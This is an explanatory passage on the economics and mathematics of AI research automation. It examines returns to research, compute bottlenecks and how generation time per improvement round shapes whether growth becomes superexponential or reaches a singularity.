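The constant δ only sets the units. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52%. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate that the same researchers achieve falls by about 29% each time A doubles.

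When AI supplies the labour and the number of chips is fixed, L grows in proportion to A, and ε = λ − β. It is hard to measure λ and β separately, but their ratio is easier. This ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate only if λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So over a period of steady growth, r is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Anyone with data on both can estimate it while people still do the research. Since β = λ/r,

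ε = λ(1 − 1/r)

The sign of ε depends only on whether r is above 1. Its size also depends on λ, and ε can't exceed λ however large r is.

β covers every cause of rising difficulty, so an estimate of r combines the difficulty of understanding a design with every other cause.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases,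 but r is about 0.6 in the first, below the threshold of 1, and about 1.7 in the second.

### Returns in past research

Ideas have been getting harder to find in almost every field economists have studied. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, which found that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors required ever more research. This shows that β is above zero, but r can still be well above 1. Davidson has estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though Forethought warns these figures may be somewhat too high.

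The most careful historical estimates for software come from Epoch AI, where Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published a survey of methods in 2024. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) presents a table with their figure for chess programs, two later estimates by Ho and Parker Whitfill, and other Epoch estimates that Eth and Davidson collected. The last column gives the exponent implied by each central estimate, assuming λ is 0.6.

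| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | ε if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −0.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | — | 0.05 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.12 |
| Computer vision (earlier Epoch estimate) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 0.17 |
| Data efficiency of game-playing AI | 1.6 | — | 0.23 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.28 |
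| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | — | 0.43 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, and the one for language models, which matters most here, has a range entirely above 1. But all these estimates depend on rough proxies for research effort, such as the number of researchers in a field. The figures for vision measure training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently they run once trained. Computing power also grew enormously over the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from having more chips for experiments.

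Eth and Davidson adjust for such problems by judgement. They raise r to a best guess of 1 to 4, because efficiency figures leave out new abilities and because techniques such as fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training. They then lower this range to 0.5 to 2 for a world in which computing power has stopped growing. If λ is 0.6, the lower range corresponds to an ε between −0.6 and 0.3.

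Progress can be fast even when r is low. Suppose r is 0.7, software efficiency first doubles in a month, and no effort is duplicated. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this might roughly match the recent pace of AI progress from all sources, and it would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

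### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a fuller model for Forethought, which simulates what happens after AI takes over all AI research. They define this as the point at which a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. The results depend mainly on three parameters:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves at that point than it did in 2020–2024. They use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
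- The returns to research, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software is how far efficiency can still rise. They put it at 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

Their research equation includes computing power for experiments as a separate, fixed input. They assume labour accounts for half of research progress, so ε = 0.5λ − β. Their median values are λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which makes ε about 0.05. Each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the last, so growth is only slightly faster than exponential.

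Davidson and Houlden reach their figure of 1.2 for r through a long chain of adjustments to Epoch's 1.4 for computer vision. They double the 1.4 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise the result to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run. Then they reduce it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because some past algorithms worked only on the larger machines that had just become available. Finally, they subtract 0.5 for the easy improvements that researchers will have used up by 2030. The final figure is close to the first, but r was more than three times as high partway through. Leaving out just the last step would raise ε from 0.05 to about 0.12.

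In the simulations, r also falls steadily as software approaches its limits. Across all the simulations, software improvements alone have a roughly 60% chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance of compressing at least ten.

In the median case, nearly all of the speed comes from the constant k in the growth equation, and very little comes from acceleration (ε). The initial speed-up multiplies the pace of software progress by eight. The pace then rises by only another 25–30% before r drops below 1, about a sixth of the way to the limits. Faster acceleration requires a higher r. With r at 2.5, close to the median among the simulations that accelerate at all, ε starts at 0.18, and the pace of progress doubles with every five or six doublings of software.

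The ceilings are the weakest part of the model. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training an AI able to take over the research would take between a hundred and a million times the computation a person uses in a lifetime of learning. They list ways to improve on human learning, such as more data, better data and fewer physical constraints, and their guesses for these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. They cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains might overlap.

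The study allowed that better data might make learning 300 times as efficient, but one critic found nothing in it to rule out 3,000 or three million times. Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was wider than the range he had used. When he raised the upper figure from 10 to 16, the chance of at least ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, but the chance of at least three years' progress barely changed. The ceilings therefore affect how far an explosion goes much more than whether it starts.

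### Can research labour replace computing power?

If AI researchers become a million times as numerous while the computers for their experiments stay the same, they may have to wait for results. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If labour and computing power have equal weight in research, this million-fold rise in labour increases effective research effort about 250,000-fold when σ is 2, a thousandfold when σ is 1, and only twofold when σ is 0.5.

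The exponent ε also depends on σ. When σ is above 1, ε eventually equals λ − β, as before. When σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's share of research, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. When σ is below 1, the shortage of computing power cancels the contribution of extra labour, and ε eventually equals −β. Growth would then be slower than exponential unless ideas got easier to find.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If companies respond by using far more computing power per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. This reasoning gives an estimate of 2.58, high enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible.

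But larger models also require larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu ran a second version in which the input was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

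The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research used a third as much computing power as training at every company in every year, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, even the optimistic version gave 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and ideas depend on each other.

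The main question is whether small experiments are informative about large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, which suggests that small experiments can be informative. However, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without individual innovations and found in 2025 that most of the efficiency gains since 2012 depended on scale. Only about a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years would have helped small and large models alike. If this pattern comes from the nature of the algorithms, progress could slow sharply once computing power stops growing. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they kept getting larger machines.

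### Is the loop already strong enough?

AI already does part of AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the resulting feedback is now. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Raising a model's score by one point takes software that is roughly 15% more efficient. They estimate r at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each one-point gain therefore takes about 15% more research effort than the last. Progress can accelerate without more people or chips only if a model that scores one point higher makes the company's research at least 15% more productive.

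Scores rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that working with a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. If the models gave almost no productivity benefit at the start of that period, productivity rose by about 9% per point. With λ at 0.6, the exponent is about −0.25, so progress would slow down unless outside inputs grew.

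Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. But they also think the benefit per point is rising. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The threshold is also sensitive to r. If r were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold would be only about 8% per point, and the loop would already have passed it.

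A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI might be much better at improving some parts of the software than others. If a kernel already runs at half its maximum possible speed, for example, AI can at most double its speed. A company could therefore see superexponential growth for a while and then slow down as the remaining work shifted to parts that AI could not improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

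### Tadepalli's two conditions

In the standard equation, research depends only on the total amount of labour. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI finds this implausible, so his model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which includes doing the same task better, is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

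Greater efficiency cannot replace the ability to do more tasks, or vice versa, because research needs all of its tasks. If AI does 90% of the tasks and becomes ever more efficient at them, people still have to do the other 10%, and their work increasingly limits the pace of research. With Tadepalli's baseline value for σ, 0.61, even unlimited computing power could raise research capacity only about 370-fold. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the limit would be tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. If AI instead learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, so it gains no research labour.

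Each kind of progress has its own returns to research. With people and chips held fixed, growth can accelerate indefinitely only if both returns exceed 1. In the long run, the lower of the two determines ε.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides an annual growth rate of 0.92 (about 2.5-fold a year) by a growth rate for research staff of 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07. Capability takes more steps, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks:

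1. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. This is a growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. About 46% of that growth came from software, and the rest came from computing power, which the model holds fixed. This leaves about 0.89.
3. Data on how long tasks take people suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The human share therefore shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year.
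4. Dividing by 1 − σ, or 0.39, gives the rate at which the limit on research capacity rises, about 3.0. Dividing this by the growth of research staff gives returns of 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

| | Baseline returns | 95% of simulations | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
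| Both | — | — | 49% |

Growth accelerated indefinitely in 49% of the simulations. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it reflects input ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck seems more robust, since efficiency had the lower returns of the two in 80% of simulations. But it relies on a baseline estimate of how task lengths are distributed, which comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. When Tadepalli included tasks of one hour or more, each doubling of the horizon automated about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%.

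The baseline of 1.07 for efficiency is even less certain. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to one that uses the falling price of running AI models. Three of the four are between 0.92 and 1.17. The fourth, Gundlach and colleagues' figure for gains that don't depend on scale, is only 0.09. Leaving it out would raise the returns to about 1.26, and using it alone would lower them to about 0.1. Counting computing power for experiments as a research input would lower them to 0.8. These choices are all defensible, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether progress would accelerate. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

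### A central estimate just above zero

Taken at face value, Tadepalli's baseline gives almost exactly the "slightly superexponential" curve. Efficiency has the lower returns, so r is 1.07. With λ assumed to be 0.6, ε is 0.6 × (1 − 1/1.07), or about 0.04. Each doubling then takes 2.7% less time than the last, so the doubling time halves only after about 25 doublings, when efficiency has grown more than 30-million-fold. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold gain takes just under nine years, compared with ten years under exponential growth.

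This is close to the 0.05 from Davidson and Houlden's median values, but the two estimates aren't independent. Both draw on Epoch's work on computer vision, and both combine inputs by judgement.

The ranges are also far too wide to single out this case. Tadepalli's range for efficiency, 0.45 to 2.52, corresponds to an ε between about −0.7 and 0.36. If the returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which roughly matches his simulations, only about one simulation in six has efficiency returns between 1 and 1.2, where ε is between 0 and 0.1. In most of the others, growth is either slower than exponential or accelerates much more. The best guess is therefore close to Kurzweil's suggestion that difficulty and skill grow at nearly the same rate, but the data don't show that anything keeps them matched.

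### Forecasts that assume acceleration

Some forecasters build acceleration into their models instead of deriving it from returns to research. The *AI 2027* timelines model does this with its 10% rule (ε of about 0.15), which would need an r of about 1.33 if λ is 0.6. The rule applies to the length of task that AI can complete, not to efficiency, but the two exponents are roughly comparable because software has recently raised both at similar rates (0.89 a year for task length and 0.92 for efficiency).

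An r of 1.33 is well within the published ranges, so the assumption was not extreme. But titotal's objection that it lacks evidence still applies, since the estimates above could equally support 3% or no acceleration. Forethought estimated about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027* after AI takes over research.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since moved its forecasts earlier several times. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the project had slightly shortened its timelines again and reported more confidence in its model.

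The change in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 was much larger. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

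That evidence concerns how fast research is going and how much of it AI does, which directly affects only k. An earlier date could still affect ε indirectly because, Eth and Davidson argue, the sooner AI takes over research, the fewer easy improvements people will have used up by then. In Davidson and Houlden's calculation, the deduction from r for used-up improvements would be about 0.2 by 2027 instead of 0.5 by 2030, which would leave r at about 1.5 and ε at about 0.1. But if AI has sped up research in the meantime, it has also used up the easy improvements sooner.

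### What the estimates combine

None of these estimates isolates the difficulty of understanding a design, so the historical record is compatible with three cases that have very different implications for growth. With r at 1.07 and λ at 0.6, β is 0.56. Suppose a third of β exists because researchers find each new design harder to understand, and an AI could avoid this problem completely. Then β would fall to 0.37, r would rise to 1.6, and ε would rise from 0.04 to 0.23. If understanding instead accounts for almost none of β, even perfect self-understanding would leave the exponent almost unchanged. In the third case, AI systems find their own designs harder to understand than people did, so β would be higher than in the past and growth could easily be slower than exponential.

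The estimates also come from a period in which people did nearly all the research. Research effort grew mainly because companies hired more people, whose abilities stayed roughly the same. AI researchers would become more capable as well as more numerous, and nobody has data on what researchers far better than people would find. Davidson and Houlden convert each gain in ability into an equivalent number of extra copies, which is reasonable for extending the trend a little but gets less reliable the further AI moves beyond human ability. Tadepalli's model doesn't cover fully automated research, because it always leaves some tasks to people.

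Headcount is already becoming a poor measure of research effort, since AI does a growing part of the work. An analyst who counted only people would see efficiency rising faster than staff and conclude that r had gone up, even if each improvement took as much total work as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want AI companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These figures would improve the estimates of r considerably. Estimating the part of β that comes from understanding would require a different kind of study. For example, a study could give the same researchers two equally efficient systems, one much harder to understand than the other, and compare how much work it takes to improve each by another 10%.

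## How the time taken by each round changes the curve

The growth equation assumes that every gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to train and test a new system before that system can help build the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative analyzes how this delay affects growth. He finds that growth can be much faster than exponential without leading to a singularity, and that a singularity depends mainly on how quickly the rounds get shorter.

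### Between exponential growth and a singularity

In the growth equation, any ε above zero leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this result is specific to equations that raise capability to a power. He replaces kA^(1+ε) with any positive function f(A) and asks how long capability takes to become infinite. At capability A, a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting capability to infinity. The curve reaches a singularity after that time if the integral is finite, and never does if it is infinite.

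Suppose ln A starts at 1, and let u = ln A. If f(A) = A ln A, the integral of 1/f(A) becomes the integral of 1/u, which grows without limit. If f(A) = A(ln A)^2, it becomes the integral of 1/u^2 from 1 to infinity, which equals 1, so squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a singularity.

With f(A) = A ln A, capability grows as a double exponential, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year, capability goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, 100 million and 10^16. Despite this speed, capability is still finite at every date.

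The roboticist Hans Moravec had come across this boundary earlier. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), he imagined computers producing all new knowledge and varied how much each piece of knowledge sped them up. When each piece multiplied their speed, he got a singularity from the equation that Yudkowsky used nine years later. He thought this assumption too optimistic because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. When speed rose in proportion to knowledge, growth was only exponential, but when speed rose as the square of knowledge, the result was again a singularity. He could not solve the cases in between at the time, but in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) he solved one, in which a logarithmic factor gives a double exponential.

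Growth might follow A log A if two effects multiply. Ord suggests that A could be the number of AI researchers, with each one's contribution rising as log A because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had made a similar argument about the internet, which Sandberg (2009) recounts in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Kurzweil thought that the internet's value to each user rises as the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value grows as n log n.

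Kurzweil also had a separate model that gave a double exponential, but Sandberg finds it hard to justify the model's assumption that computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate whatever happens to knowledge. If greater knowledge also increased the resources, the model would again produce a singularity. Ord regards A log A as a narrow target, since duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth below it. He would have treated this case as a footnote if improvement were continuous.

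### Improvement comes in rounds

Suppose each round adds A^2 to capability A. In a continuous model with dA/dt = A^2, capability that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one unit of time. In discrete rounds, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million, which is roughly double-exponential growth. If every round takes equally long, capability is still finite at any date, because only finitely many rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount.

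A singularity therefore requires the generation time, the time one full round takes, to shrink towards zero. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a process in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that the rate of this progress was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once AIs doing research had added as much capacity as the human community, the halving time would drop to two years, and it would keep dropping as money bought more of them. If a year's spending at the initial price bought a tenth of the human community's capacity, the model reached infinity after about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it took a little over 21 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but still thought a hundredfold expansion within the 11 years very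 likely.

Ord's theorem states what such a process needs in general. Capability has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord shows this with two imaginary processes. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A. This process has no singularity, because its total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. This process does have a singularity, because its rounds take about 100 years in total while the sum of its gains grows without limit.

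These processes also show that the theorem is of little use for predicting the near future. If both start with a capability of 1, each takes about two years to complete four rounds. By then the first has reached a number with 620 digits, and the second has reached about 3. Someone who worried only about singularities would therefore overlook the process that grows far more during those two years.

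A continuous model with a delay leads to the same conclusion. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) let research labour depend on how capable AI was some fixed time ago, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on how capable it is now. They prove that a delay of any length prevents the singularity. In their example, ε is 0.39 and capability initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months. Without a delay, capability becomes infinite after about 17 months. With a three-month delay it never does, though its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof doesn't cover systems in which some of the feedback is instantaneous.

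That example has much stronger feedback than the central estimates of ε in the last section, which were about 0.05. When ε is small, the delay takes longer to become important. If ε = 0.1 and the first doubling takes one year, doublings don't shorten to three months until the twenty-first. Until then, a three-month delay would slow progress somewhat but would not be the main influence on the curve.

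### Four phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. If they have a minimum length, and each round improves capability by a fixed percentage, he expects growth to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is superexponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
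4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose that each round raises capability by half and that the first takes a year. Each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, until rounds reach a minimum length of one month. They reach it after 24 rounds, or just over nine years, when capability has grown about 17,000-fold. If the rounds had kept shrinking, the singularity would have come after ten years. Instead, capability grows about 130-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold at the start, until it nears the ceiling. During the second phase, the curve matches the growth equation with ε at about 0.26. Someone who fitted the equation to those nine years would see no sign that the acceleration was about to end.

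The third phase is exponential only because each round is assumed to raise capability by a fixed percentage. If each round instead added a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly once the rounds stopped getting shorter. If the percentage gain kept rising from round to round, growth would stay faster than exponential, but still without a singularity.

The ceiling might be far below the greatest intelligence physically possible. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network may be much less capable than some other kind of system with the same computing power. Training data might also lack information needed for some skills.

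### What keeps a round from getting shorter

The shortest possible round depends on what the AI is improving. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning the program that surrounds a model, through months for better pre-training, to decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The quickest improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out soon if nothing else changes.

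Genewein and colleagues describe several obstacles that could lengthen a round or keep it from getting shorter. Digital researchers may think at superhuman speed, but they still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. They also can't speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit. Testing is hard too, because people can't easily check the work of a system that is better than they are. An open-ended goal such as scientific progress would be a more general test than a benchmark, but it gives feedback slowly.

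A more speculative friction is the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones without interacting with the world. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to general relativity. If AI has to test new concepts against physical reality, they argue, self-improvement could be limited to the speed of empirical science. Greater intelligence doesn't make a chemical reaction run faster. The hypothesis looks weakest for mathematics, where AI has recently proved many new results and can check them without experiments.

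Better AI could counter some of these frictions by choosing experiments more carefully, so that it needs fewer, or by helping to build new tests. AI researchers are also far easier to add than human ones. The eighteenfold increase in research on chips took decades, whereas Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning computers, or within weeks by installing new ones. They conclude that the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor friction. Their argument is good where the work can be divided, but extra researchers can't shorten an experiment that has to run for a month.

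### When understanding takes a fixed time

Ord's result applies to any step with a minimum length, though he does not discuss self-understanding specifically. Suppose a round takes ten months, one of which is spent working out how the new system behaves. If nothing can speed up this step, a round can never take less than a month. As in Amdahl's law, rounds can therefore get at most ten times faster, however clever the system becomes.

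A fixed step differs from the complexity brake, which lowers ε because each new design is harder to understand than the last. Suppose that every round doubles capability and that the first takes ten months. With neither obstacle, ε = 1 and each round takes half as long as the one before. With a fixed step, nine months of the work halves each round, but the remaining month never gets shorter. If the complexity brake lowers ε to 0.1, the whole round gets shorter, but only by about 7% each time.

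| Gain in capability | No brake (months) | Fixed step (months) | Drag on the exponent (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 rounds) | 19 | 22 | 44 |
| About a thousandfold (10 rounds) | 20 | 28 | 75 |
| About a million-fold (20 rounds) | 20 | 38 | 112 |
| About a trillion-fold (40 rounds) | 20 | 58 | 140 |

With the fixed step, growth accelerates sharply at first and then settles at one doubling a month. On a logarithmic graph, the curve bends upwards and then becomes a straight line. With the drag, the curve bends gently all the way and reaches a singularity after 149 months. It overtakes the fixed-step curve only about half a day before that, when capability has grown more than 10^39-fold.

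In this example, a fixed time per round rules out a singularity, but over any range that could matter it slows growth much less than a reduced exponent does. This is because a reduced exponent can slow the whole takeoff, while a fixed time per round limits only its top speed.

The effect also depends on whether understanding takes up time or researchers. Li and colleagues consider what happens when part of the AI workforce moves from improving capabilities to other work, such as oversight. Moving a constant share only delays the singularity, but moving a rising share can prevent it. With their central values, growth becomes merely exponential if the share reaches 47% at ten times the starting capability and 85% at a thousand times. If the other work is understanding each new system, a constant share of researchers lowers k, and a rising share lowers ε.

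### How fixed would the step be?

The weakest assumption in the fixed-step example is that nothing can speed up the study of a new system. Much of this study is running tests and analysing the results, and more capable AI could probably do both faster. Suppose the study takes a month in the first round and 10% less time in each later one. The studies then take ten months in total and the rest of the work takes 18, so infinitely many rounds fit into 28 months and the singularity returns. A lasting minimum time is more plausible where the study involves people or physical experiments, for example if a company wants to see how customers use a system over several weeks.

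A developer could also start the next round before finishing the study, or skip the study. If trial and error works well enough, skipping it might reduce capability only a little, but the developer would be building on a system whose behaviour nobody had checked. The minimum time per round then depends on how much developers insist on knowing and how quickly they can find it out.

The study could instead take longer as systems become more capable. If each study took 5% longer than the last, the twentieth would take two and a half months and the fortieth almost seven. With a fixed percentage gain per round, growth would then be slower than exponential, even if the rest of the work took no time.

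Even a lasting minimum on the time per round might not make progress manageable. In the example, one doubling a month is more than a 4,000-fold gain every year. Ord stresses that merely making progress ten times faster could be dangerous, partly because the leader's advantage over its rivals would grow. A company three months behind has about 80% of the leader's capability when capability doubles every ten months, but only an eighth when it doubles every month.

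### Why measured returns cannot settle the question

Ord warns that no measurement over a finite range, including current data, can show whether growth will explode without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation. The answer depends on whether the integral of 1/f(A) is finite, which depends on f at every level of capability, including levels that no system has reached. Growth that is slow now may speed up enough later to make up for it, and growth that is fast now may later slow down enough to cancel its early lead.

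The double exponential, with f(A) = A ln A, has no singularity, but an analyst who measured its exponent near a capability of a thousand would get about 1.14, and near a million about 1.07. Either figure could be mistaken for slightly superexponential growth with a singularity ahead. Ord gives another case, in which monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% and then 30%. If the pattern continues, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t^2), where t is in months, without a singularity.

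Even the easier question of whether growth is accelerating can take a long time to answer. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see, assuming that improvements arrive at random and that the observer knows the initial rate and exactly how much acceleration to look for. If each improvement is 10% and ε is 0.04, their formula gives about 130 improvements for a 5% chance of error, by which point capability would have grown more than 200,000-fold.

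Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at whether the exponent is changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reporting doubling times instead would not be enough, because they can shrink towards zero while every round takes as long as before.

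Companies could also report how much of each round they spend working out how the new system behaves. In the fixed-step example, this share rises from 10% in the first round to 47% in the fourth, well before growth settles at its final pace. With a drag on the exponent, the share might not rise like this, because growing difficulty could slow every part of the work.
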